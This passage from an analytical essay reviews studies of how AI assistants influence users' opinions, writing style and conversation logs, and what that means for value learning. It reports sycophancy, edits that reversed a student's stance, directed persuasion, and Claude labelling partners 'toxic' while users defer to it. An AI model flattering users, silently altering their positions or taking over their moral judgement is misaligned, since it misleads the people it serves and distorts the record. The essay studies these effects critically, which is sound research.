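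Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments in which people described an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Participants first said which they would prefer, but the researchers assigned them at random. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger.

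Most of that gap seems to come from the conversations with strangers, which, like those with an AI, lasted only a few minutes. Judging by the group sizes, about 68 per cent of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one at the outset, so the share preferring an AI rose by only two or three points in that group. Among those assigned to a stranger, it fell from about 62 to 45.5 per cent.

A changed preference for AI support can also be well informed. After talking to an AI, participants rated its emotional support more highly than they had expected to, perhaps because they had learned what it could do. But they may also have adjusted their preferences to what they could get, like a patient who cannot get an appointment and comes to feel that she never much liked doctors. A record of her later choices would not show whether she had found something better or become used to what was available.

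*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied longer conversations over a shorter period. Its 992 participants sought relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the model had access to earlier sessions, another had access to the participant's answers to a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

Over the five days, how close participants felt to the model and how competent and useful they found it depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Seeking the model's advice could also affect how willing people said they were to seek advice from humans. Because every group talked to an AI, the design cannot fully separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering similar questions every day.

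Personalisation also seems to matter less than one might expect for directed influence. In experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, adapting arguments to the user made only a small difference compared with model size, later training and rhetorical strategy. If so, a widely used assistant could influence many people with much the same arguments, and would be more likely to move them in the same direction.

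Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, falls between directed and undirected influence. A sycophantic assistant has no fixed position and supports whatever position each user brings. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to be considerate in personal conflicts.

Sycophancy might push two political camps apart without changing the average opinion, but in a personal quarrel it can push both people the same way. Two neighbours who disagree about a fence, for example, could each become surer of being right and less willing to make amends. A value learner that learned from their later behaviour would underestimate how much people in general care about reconciliation.

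### Whether short shifts add up

The evidence for the first premise is strong in the case of directed influence. One-sided assistants changed the opinions that thousands of people reported, and random assignment makes it unlikely that something else caused the difference. The evidence on ordinary assistants is more limited but still supports the premise. Neutral conversations briefly changed people's reported priorities, and a month of open conversation changed whom people would confide in.

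The second premise requires changes that are large, lasting or shared enough to matter. Directed influence could distort a survey noticeably. If as many people used the assistant as in the earlier survey example, an effect as large as the one in the social media experiment would produce the same 6-point error. The assistant would have to favour one side consistently, and its effect would have to last until the survey.

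For undirected influence, much depends on how much of one conversation's effect remains when the next begins. Suppose every conversation moves a person's score by *s* in the same direction and a share *r* of the total shift survives until the next one. After many conversations, the shift just before each new one approaches

*s* × *r* / (1 − *r*)

If *s* is 0.4 points, roughly the shift in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, nothing builds up when *r* is zero. If a quarter survives, the shift between conversations levels off at about 0.13 points, and if half survives, it levels off at 0.4. If nine-tenths survived, it would reach 3.6 points, which is implausible on a six-point scale, so the effect of each conversation would presumably shrink long before that.

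The existing data do not show which case is realistic. The estimates for the last task were near zero, but the reported results imply a standard error of about 0.13 points, so a remaining shift of 0.1 or even 0.2 points could have gone undetected. People might also get used to the assistant, so that later conversations influence them less.

The month-long study by Shi and colleagues does not settle the matter either, because it compares preferences only at the start and the end. A change that grew steadily would look the same as one that happened in the first few days and then stopped. The study also measured a preference for AI itself, which people might revise after a month of using AI even if their broader values stayed the same.

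Trials that could answer this would have to be long and large. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups requires about 16/*d*² people in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes 64 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600. If the completion rate were as low as in the trial with OpenAI, researchers would have to enrol about 4,100 people per group. They would also need to measure participants' values several times during the period of assistant use and again some weeks after it ended.

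The trials would also need people who have used assistants very little. Participants in the Hong Kong experiment had already used generative AI for about 26 months on average, and nearly half of those in the month-long study used ChatGPT at least a few times a week. Experiments with such experienced users can measure the effect of further conversations, but not how much years of earlier use had already changed both the treatment and control groups.

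Even a shift that soon fades could affect value data, because people often write, rate and choose while using an assistant or just afterwards. If an assistant makes the shopkeeper think more about her own business for ten minutes, and she sends her objection to the council in that time, the letter will reflect those priorities. Her values may return to normal by the evening, but a learner that reads the letter years later will have no record of that change.

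## How assistants change what people write

The shopkeeper's letter to the council can misrepresent her values even if the assistant never changes her mind. In most of the experiments on opinions, participants reported their views directly, but a learner that works from text has to infer people's views from their writing.

An assistant can change a text's style (its vocabulary, grammar and tone) or its stance (the position it takes and the reasons it gives). It can also reduce variety across authors, so that their texts differ less than their views do. Suppose a resident uses an assistant to edit a letter to the town council. If the assistant only turns "can't" into "cannot", it changes only the letter's style. If it adds a request for a trial period she never wanted, it changes her apparent stance. If it adds that request to every resident's letter, the council also sees less of how residents'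 views differ.

### An essay about money and happiness

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked.

Those 55 people varied widely in how much they used the AI. Twelve refused to let it write any of their essay, and another 16 took less than 40 per cent of their text from it. The remaining 27 relied on it heavily. Compared with the control group's essays, theirs contained half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives, were 69 per cent more likely to stay neutral on the question, and cited experts and statistics more often. They also resembled one another much more closely. The lighter users' essays looked much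 like those of people who had no AI.

The figure for neutral essays is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers randomised access to the model, not how heavily people used it. People with no strong view about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people given access with the control group would avoid this problem. If the lighter users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, that comparison would show a rise of about 34 per cent, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

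Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their actual opinions. The heavy users did rate their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs. But the questionnaires described in the paper covered attitudes to language models, creativity and writing preferences, not what each person thought about money. A neutral essay could therefore misreport its writer's opinion, or it could accurately reflect the view of someone who was undecided or whom the model had persuaded.

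### Edits to finished essays

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested a more cautious use of AI, in which a person writes a full draft and the model only edits it. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had written essays for or against self-driving cars and revised them after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay. They could then compare each model's edits with the student's own revision, which served as the counterfactual baseline because it was made without AI.

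When the students revised, their use of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5 per cent. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent.

Some edits also changed the writer's stance. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, and that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". From the edited essay, a value learner would wrongly infer that the student wanted self-driving cars, provided they were introduced efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edits tended to move essays towards supporting self-driving cars. This part of their analysis is qualitative,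 so it is unclear how often an edit reverses a writer's conclusion.

Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how much revision changed each essay. They converted every draft into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The students' revisions shifted their essays' embeddings slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further, mostly in the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. The researchers interpret this as a change of meaning, though embeddings may also reflect style.

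### Rewritten life stories

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) uses the same embedding program but concludes, more reassuringly, that AI rewriting mainly changed the form of texts and left their content alone. He had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 short personal stories from sources such as oral histories and Reddit. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 against their originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts.

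The two findings are compatible. A rewritten text can stay far closer to its original than to any other text and still move in the same direction as every other rewrite. But for value learning, a high similarity score is only limited evidence that a rewrite preserved the values expressed in the original. The score might barely change if an edit turned "the benefits outweigh the risks" into "the risks outweigh the benefits", because the words are the same.

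Van Nuenen tracked 13 features of style, and on average all three models changed each feature in the same direction. When the models were asked to improve the story, contractions fell by 31 per cent, commas rose by two-thirds, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 per cent. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller on average, but did little to prevent the loss of first-person pronouns.

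Some of these changes affect what a learner could infer about motives. Words such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer, while abstract nouns and phrases such as "looking back" became more common. As a result, the rewrites contained fewer of the explicit reasons people had given. In one story, the narrator messages a stranger with the screen name "disgusting trash" and describes themselves as loving to keep everyone around them happy. Claude, told to preserve the author's voice, changed this love to a "deep, almost instinctive need" and added that the narrator felt "not proud, not accomplished" afterwards, though the quoted part of the original mentions neither feeling.

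The rewrites also made authors sound more alike. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its source by style alone. This worked for 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites but only 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1 per cent of Gemini's. Random guessing would work 0.3 per cent of the time. Yet the vocabulary within each story became more varied, by 53 per cent on one measure, so a richer vocabulary in each text doesn't show that authors still sound different from one another.

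No authors took part in this experiment. Some would surely have rejected sentences like the one about pride, but they might not have caught everything. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) combined 19 interviews with records of 1,291 writing sessions. They found that writers felt in full control while topics from the assistant's suggestions turned up in their finished essays, even after accounting for text that writers had accepted directly.

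### Fewer arguments

Early experiments on writing with chatbots found evidence that assistants reduce variety. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. Padmakumar and He found that essays written with an instruction-following model were less diverse across authors. In an experiment on fiction, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but made the stories more similar to each other.

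In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured variety in the arguments themselves. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates, in which several invited writers had answered the same question. They then had models from five companies answer the same questions. They counted an essay's main argument as unique if no other essay in the same group had substantially the same one in that debate. By this measure, 65.3 per cent of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'.

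One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models wrote essays in favour of keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others discussed the religious meaning of purification, differences between cultures and the futility of trying to control suburban life. In debates with two clear sides, 63 per cent of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76 per cent of the human essays.

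This comparison probably overstates how much assistants change ordinary writing. Newspaper editors presumably invite contributors partly because they disagree with one another, so essays by nine randomly chosen readers would have overlapped more. The models also wrote their essays without a human co-writer, whereas someone who asks an assistant for help usually brings an opinion.

Kim and colleagues gave each model a human writer's main argument, tone and a short biography, and had it supply the supporting reasons. Among human essays that shared a main argument, 41 per cent of the supporting reasons were unique, compared with an average of 18.4 per cent when a single model wrote on behalf of different people. Similarly, the shopkeeper supplied the complaint about deliveries, and the assistant added the points about older customers and the trial period. Her letter's ending is also typical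 of the models, which moved from a supporting reason to a proposal more than twice as often as human writers did.

Asking the models for a wide range of answers helped, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together produced 98 per cent of the arguments that several people had made and 68 per cent of those that only one person had made. A learner trained mostly on assisted text would therefore be most likely to miss concerns that few people share. Training could make this worse, because automatic evaluators, including some trained on human preferences, favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unusual ones.

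### Estimating how much text is assisted

How much these effects distort value data depends on how much of the text was written with an assistant. Writers seldom disclose that they used one, but researchers can estimate the share of assisted text in a large collection without identifying which texts were assisted.

One way to estimate how many texts were written with an assistant is to measure excess vocabulary. Researchers use earlier years to project how often a word should appear, then compare this with how often it does. If "delve" should appear in 1 abstract in 100 but appears in 3, an assistant probably accounts for about 2 of them. This is a minimum for the assisted share, since many assisted abstracts won't contain the word. Kobak and colleagues (2025) applied this method to millions of biomedical abstracts. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) reports that they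 found words such as "delve" and "underscore" became more than ten times as common between 2022 and 2024.

Another approach is a mixture model, which treats the collection as a blend of unassisted and model-written text. If a word has frequency *h* in unassisted text and *m* in model-written text, and α is the model-written share, then

observed frequency = (1 − α)*h* + α*m*

If *h* is 1 per cent, *m* is 11 per cent and the observed frequency is 3 per cent, then α is 20 per cent. In practice, researchers fit α to many words at once. Liang and colleagues used this kind of estimator on more than a million papers. Kosch and colleagues report that up to 22 per cent of computer science papers in late 2024 showed signs of modification by a language model.

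These estimates go wrong if the word choices of people or models change. Suppose the true share stays at 20 per cent, but authors learn that "delve" looks suspicious and delete it, so that *m* falls to 5 per cent. The observed frequency drops to 1.8 per cent, and a researcher who still uses the old values of *m* and *h* will estimate a share of 8 per cent. If *m* stays the same but unassisted authors pick up the word, so that *h* rises to 2 per cent, the researcher will estimate 28 per cent.

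Judging one document at a time is harder, because a short text offers little evidence. Kosch and colleagues list other weaknesses of detectors. Some need access to the internals of the model that wrote the text, which companies often keep closed. Others fail on text from models they were not trained on, or on text that has been slightly edited. OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was inaccurate.

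If 10 per cent of the texts in a collection are assisted, a detector that flags 90 per cent of assisted texts and 5 per cent of unassisted ones will flag 13.5 per cent of the collection. A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the correct 10 per cent from that figure. But a third of the flagged texts are unassisted, and the researcher can't tell which ones. A developer who deleted all the flagged texts would lose genuine evidence, and more of it from some groups than others, because detectors wrongly flag non-standard varieties of English more often.

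### Forty-four years of conference papers

Estimates of this kind also need to account for how writing was already changing over the long term. Kosch and colleagues analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They compared the change from 2021–2023 to 2024–2026 with every earlier change over the same length of time.

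On most of the measures of style studied, the recent shift was the largest in the conference's history. Words became longer, and the papers became harder to read. A program could usually tell whether a paper came from before or after 2024 using only words such as "of" and "across". These words reveal little about a paper's topic, so an increase in papers about AI does not fully explain the shift.

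Kosch and colleagues date the start of the change to 2021 or 2022, before CHI authors could have used ChatGPT, and conclude that language models sped up an existing trend. But their yearly figures are also consistent with a large effect. Average word length grew by about 0.1 letters between 2020 and 2023, and by about 0.4 between 2023 and 2026. The conference also grew quickly in those years and attracted new authors, and the analysis cannot separate their influence from that of AI.

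It is less clear whether the papers became more alike. The vocabulary within each paper grew more varied, which Kosch and colleagues count as evidence against homogenisation, but the same thing happened in the rewritten stories even as their authors became harder to tell apart. A more direct measure, how often different papers share the same four-word phrases, rose slightly from 2021 to 2025 and then returned to its old level in 2026.

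A change in vocabulary is weak evidence of a change in values. At CHI, "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Researchers' values did not change and then change back in four years. Several such words declined soon after people began to recognise them as signs of AI, probably because authors didn't want their writing to look AI-generated. "Underscore" kept rising and was ten times as common in 2026 as in 2022, so the decline of "delve" doesn't mean that authors had stopped using assistants.

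Style can also change while stance stays the same. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" were about as common at CHI after 2024 as before. Conversely, adding or deleting a single "not" can reverse a conclusion and leave the vocabulary almost unchanged. A value learner needs to know what people support, what they would give up for it and why, and it can learn little about any of these from counts of individual words.

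### Traces of a native language

Writing in a second language often carries traces of the author's first one. Japanese has no articles, for example, so Japanese authors may use fewer of them in English. Utami and Sasano trained programs to guess authors' native languages from the abstracts of language technology papers, and tested the programs on eight groups of authors in three periods.

| Program | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
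|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Qwen3 | 72.8% correct | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Based on Gemma 3 | 71.8% correct | 62.8% | 59.0% |

Guessing at random would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Only the earlier decline was statistically significant, and it coincided with the spread of better machine translation from 2016. The later decline could be due to chance, since the test included only 50 abstracts per language in each period. Utami and Sasano also inferred native languages from names and institutions, so some of the labels will be wrong. Chinese authors were no harder to identify in the last period than in the first. One speculative explanation is that they use Chinese models, which may standardise English differently.

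When Utami and Sasano had models rewrite the abstracts, the traces weakened far more than they had between any two periods. The actual decline is smaller, presumably because many authors use AI selectively or not at all. These traces are stylistic, so losing them does not show that Japanese and American researchers now want the same things. But the loss could make it harder for a learner to check whose values a collection of anonymous texts represents.

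### Words that spread into speech

Assistants may influence recorded speech as well as writing. Yakura and colleagues found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in spontaneous academic conversation on podcasts. According to Kosch and colleagues, Yakura's team used a synthetic control to link the rise to ChatGPT's release. This method estimates what would have happened without an event by combining other data series that had followed the same path before it.

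The speakers may have picked the words up from a chatbot, from colleagues who use one or from things they had read. This spread into speech complicates estimates of assisted text, because it raises *h*, the frequency of a word in unassisted writing. Transcripts of a citizens' assembly could also contain an assistant's vocabulary even if nobody there had used one. But a change in someone's vocabulary, such as saying "delve" on a podcast, is not evidence that her preferences have changed.

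### What a value learner would collect

The third premise is that changes caused by assistants enter the records that a later value learner would use. This clearly holds for scholarly writing. Peer reviews are especially relevant because reviewers have to say what is good or bad about someone else's work.

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, forbids reviewers to generate their reviews with AI, but a detector made by Pangram classified 21 per cent of the reviews for its 2026 conference as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had each received one such review and one written by a person. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. (The paper's abstract gives this difference as a full point.) The human reviews were 58 per cent more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were more than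 twice as likely to mention reproducibility.

A learner trained on all these reviews might infer that scientists had come to care less about clear writing and more about whether others can repeat their results. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers cannot explain the gap. But reviewers who hand the job to AI may already have had different priorities, and detector errors could also have affected the comparison.

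In other genres, the effect on the whole record depends on the share of assisted text and how much assistance changes it. Suppose 30 per cent of unassisted opinion essays are neutral, and heavy use of an assistant raises this by the 69 per cent that Abdulhai and colleagues measured, to about 51 per cent. If a fifth of essays are heavily assisted, 34 per cent of the collection will be neutral, and a learner will overestimate the share of undecided people by 4 percentage points. The loss of unusual arguments could matter more, because an argument that only one person in a thousand would make can disappear from a collection with almost no effect on averages.

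The estimates by Kobak, Liang and Kosch and their colleagues all concern academic papers, and academics took up AI early. None of the estimates covers letters, diaries, opinion pieces or fiction, where people say more about what they love, fear and regret. A scientist's heavy use of AI for abstracts is little evidence of whether she uses it for personal letters. The experiments show that assistants can change arguments, fiction and personal stories, but not how often people use them for such writing.

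Private writing is also harder to study. Researchers can download every paper from a conference, but most letters and diaries never become public, and those that do may come from unusual people. Van Nuenen recommends that archives record whether AI helped revise or transcribe each text and, if so, which tool. A council could do the same by adding a question to its objection form, but people would have to remember what the assistant contributed and be willing to report it.

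## Evidence from logs of real conversations

Conversation logs from AI assistants contain much of the private writing that researchers cannot collect elsewhere, such as draft letters, accounts of family quarrels and questions that people might not ask anyone else. Users choose the topics, rather than experimenters. Logs can also cover years of use and capture rare events. If one conversation in 2,100 has some worrying feature, a laboratory study of 200 conversations has only about a 9 per cent chance of including at least one.

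Logs are good evidence of how people use assistants but weaker evidence of how assistants affect them, because logs seldom show what someone thought beforehand or would have thought without the assistant.

### Diversity in WildChat

The lock-in theory predicts that ideas become less varied as models and their users learn from each other. Qiu and colleagues looked for this decline in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats. The version they used holds 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year.

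They had language models list the concepts in each conversation and pick out the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden. A clustering program arranged all the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and broader groups towards the root. To measure diversity, they take pairs of concepts from users' messages and find the smallest group that contains both. If the tree has *T* concepts and that group has *C*, then

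diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*C*) / log *T*

Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. "Fasting" and "tax evasion" might share no group smaller than the whole tree, so *T*/*C* is 1, and a collection of such pairs scores 1. "Fasting" and "prayer" might share a group of 100 religious concepts, and a collection of such pairs scores 0.5. If everyone mentions only fasting, the score is 0.

The average gives a lot of weight to repetition. Suppose a war breaks out and one mention in ten is now about it, while all the other mentions are unrelated. Only one pair in a hundred then consists of two identical concepts, but that is enough to lower the score from 1 to 0.5. The measure also records what people mention, not what they think about it. A user who argues for abortion and one who argues against it both add "abortion" to the collection, so the score could fall without anyone agreeing more, or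 stay the same while everyone came to agree.

The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper model. The diversity of all concepts fell for both models, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo the fall became a rise when Qiu and colleagues removed messages that seemed to come from automated software.

They then tested whether the slope of the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should produce a smooth curve, so a sudden change on the switching date suggests that the new version contributed to it. On value-laden concepts, the trend bent downwards at all three switches for which they had data. The result for the last GPT-3.5 update was less robust, and on one alternative measure the trend bent slightly upwards.

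Finally, they compared heavy users with themselves before and after each switch, allowing for time, language and other factors. This analysis covered 181 to 272 people, depending on the measure. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure of value-laden diversity was not (*p* = 0.07). The six estimates are also weaker evidence together than six independent estimates would be, because they come from overlapping sets of the same people's messages.

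### Other explanations for the trend

Even a real change in trend when a new version replaces the old one would not show that the feedback loop caused it, because the versions differ in more than the human data they learned from. The new version may be better at writing fiction or refuse more political questions, and users who notice will ask for different things. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence early-stage.

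The people and tasks in the data also changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Across the whole service, simple look-ups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent of conversations, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 per cent. Individual users barely changed their behaviour, and most of the trend came from newcomers who used the service differently from earlier users.

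Hicke and Tomlinson found an even larger change in WildChat, where requests to generate text rose from 22.8 to 55.3 per cent between March 2023 and August 2024. This could easily affect a count of value-laden concepts. Someone who asks for a story about a priest mentions religion without revealing her own beliefs, and many new users asking for similar stories would lower diversity even if nobody's values had changed. Comparing heavy users with themselves avoids much of this problem, but Qiu and colleagues' evidence was weakest for that comparison.

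WildChat may not represent ordinary use either. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained its models on these conversations, and they assume that WildChat resembles the use of GPT models in general. Hicke and Tomlinson cast doubt on that assumption, finding that WildChat's users looked most like Copilot's most active users and that a large share of WildChat's traffic came from software. But they compared WildChat with Copilot, so their results do not directly show how it differs from ChatGPT.

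A person's messages can also become less varied through habit. Copilot users narrowed the range of tasks and subjects they brought to the assistant by roughly 10 to 30 per cent over time. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) reports a similar pattern in how people word their requests, with phrases they used early on being 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. Someone who has learned that an assistant is good at recipes and bad at legal advice may ask it mostly about recipes, even though she cares about the law as much as before.

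In another dataset, by contrast, the range of topics grew. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The histories contain about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Whether logs show narrowing or widening seems to depend on the service, the period and the measure.

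### Values in the assistant's replies

Logs give more direct evidence about what assistants say to people. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies required judgement rather than just facts. They then had Claude models label the values in each conversation, counting as a value any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide a reply. For example, if a user complains that her job does not match its description and the assistant suggests that she reshape the role herself, the label might be "personal agency".

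The models found 3,307 different values in the replies. The most common were "helpfulness", in 23.4 per cent of conversations, and "professionalism", in 22.9 per cent. The most common user value, "authenticity", appeared in only 3.8 per cent. Some of this gap comes from the method, which counted both stated and implied values for the assistant but only stated values for users.

Huang and colleagues also classified how Claude responded to its users' values.

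| Response | Share of all 308,210 conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong or mild support | 42.7% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing (accepting the concern but suggesting another way to see it) | 6.6% |
| Mild or strong resistance | 5.4% |
| No clear user values to respond to | 35.7% |

When users showed a value, Claude supported it about two-thirds of the time. It strongly resisted mostly when people wanted harmful or unethical content. Claude mirrored users, expressing the same value they had, in 20.1 per cent of supportive conversations in which the user showed a value, compared with 15.3 per cent when it reframed their values and 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted them. These figures may be too low, because there are thousands of separate labels and near-synonyms such as "honesty" and "truthfulness" presumably don't count as a match.

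Mirroring a user's values and introducing new ones would affect value data differently. An assistant that mirrors values may strengthen them, as flattery does, without moving the user toward different ones. But Claude also tended to bring up particular values on particular subjects, such as "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice. If thousands of people with different quarrels adopted that idea, Claude would have influenced them all in the same way. The logs show that Claude offered the idea, but not whether anyone adopted it. Huang and colleagues' method does not record whether the user or the assistant raised a value first.

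Karnam and colleagues came closer to measuring uptake by looking at who steered the conversation. ChatGPT suggested how to continue in about 43 per cent of exchanges, and users followed the suggestion in a little under half of those. The share of conversations in which a user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent, increasing markedly after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

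More suggestions or longer conversations could produce this rise even if people became no easier to lead. If users follow a suggestion in one exchange out of ten, they will follow at least one in 19 per cent of two-exchange conversations and 47 per cent of six-exchange conversations. Many suggestions are also trivial, such as an offer to turn an answer into a table, but some matter more, such as the shopkeeper's trial period.

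### Handing over moral judgements

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for those in which the assistant's values might replace the user's. One of their categories, "value judgment distortion potential", covers conversations in which a user delegates moral judgements, or the understanding of her own values, to the assistant.

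A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | What the user does | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on it to judge right and wrong, for example by asking whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 |
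| Severe | Systematically hands over her moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |

About 2 per cent of conversations had some potential to distort the user's values, beliefs or actions. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In typical cases, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "manipulative", and the user accepted this with little argument.

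The rate of severe cases is less certain than it looks. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but a single level separates a rate of 1 in 210 from a rate of 1 in 2,100. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential or related risk factors.

The rates also apply to conversations, not people. If severe cases were spread evenly across users, someone with ten conversations a week would have about a 22 per cent chance of having at least one in a year. If a few users accounted for most of them, nearly everyone else would have none. Because the study treated each conversation separately, it can't show how severe cases are distributed among users.

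Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred, such as expressions of regret, and found none for value judgements in that week's data. But they point out that people may not notice a change in their values, or may notice it later and never tell the assistant. Users also nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?" Under the endorsed-process baseline, a judgement that someone knowingly sought may not be contaminated, though she might object if she knew how readily the assistant agreed with her.

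Sharma and colleagues' categories would probably leave out much of the influence that matters most for value data. In one of their examples, which is close to the shopkeeper's case, someone short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment does not reflect her position. But the classifier is meant to detect people giving up their judgement. The shopkeeper kept hers, so it would probably have rated her conversation "none" or "mild", even if thousands of people received the same suggestion.

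Moderate and severe potential also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so this comparison used more than 500,000 conversations that people had chosen to rate. The trend could reflect a change in what people rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 500 are complaints about basic failures. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 20 conversations make up 2.7 per cent of the total instead of 2 per cent. Sharma and colleagues also found increases within high-risk subjects, so a shift in topics cannot fully explain the trend.

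Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received more thumbs-up ratings than average, so training on these ratings could encourage disempowering replies. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, Sharma and colleagues used a standard reward model to select the best of up to 32 replies. This neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of replies that took over the user's judgement.

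### What the logs leave out

A log ends when the user closes the chat. It may contain the shopkeeper's letter, but it would not show whether she sent it or whether she proposed a trial period again two years later. It also would not show that a brief shift in her priorities, like the one Rahman and colleagues measured, had passed.

Logs also have no control group, because everyone in them uses an assistant, and people who dislike its influence may stop using it. A researcher can compare heavy users with light ones, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's heavy users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations, so a difference between the two groups could have existed from the start rather than resulted from use.

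Models produce most of the labels, including some that even people find hard to agree on. Hicke and Tomlinson asked two people to judge whether conversations had completed the user's task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.25, and the model's agreement with them was 0.29 for one and 0.12 for the other. Labelling is also harder when the conversations come from the model's own company. If Claude treats healthy boundaries as common sense, it may be less likely to label them as a value that Claude introduced.

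Outsiders can rarely check the results, because developers hold the data and have good privacy reasons not to release it. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own users. WildChat is public, but its users knew that others might read their chats. Donated histories avoid this problem because people wrote them before they knew about the study. However, people with embarrassing histories are presumably less likely to volunteer.

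### A trial across model versions

Developers could remove many of these uncertainties by assigning model versions at random. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised studies. Anthropic also calls for randomised trials, along with interviews and research that follows users across several conversations.

When a new version of an assistant is ready, a developer could ask for volunteers and randomly give half of them the new version while the other half keep the old one for six months. The two groups would start with a similar mix of people and tasks, and the same news events would happen during the study. Researchers could compare the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before the assistant replies. They could also survey both groups outside the app at the start, at the end and some months later, including people who had stopped using the assistant.

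To test the feedback loop, the developer would need two versions that differed only in whether their training included recent user conversations and ratings. If views became less varied among users of the version trained on that data, the loop would be a likely cause. Comparing ordinary old and new versions could not show this.

ChatGPT has enough users for a randomised trial to detect very small effects. By the rule of thumb for smaller trials, detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 40,000 people per group, a tiny fraction of those users. Randomising whole towns instead of individuals would require more people but could also measure influence that spreads from users to their neighbours.

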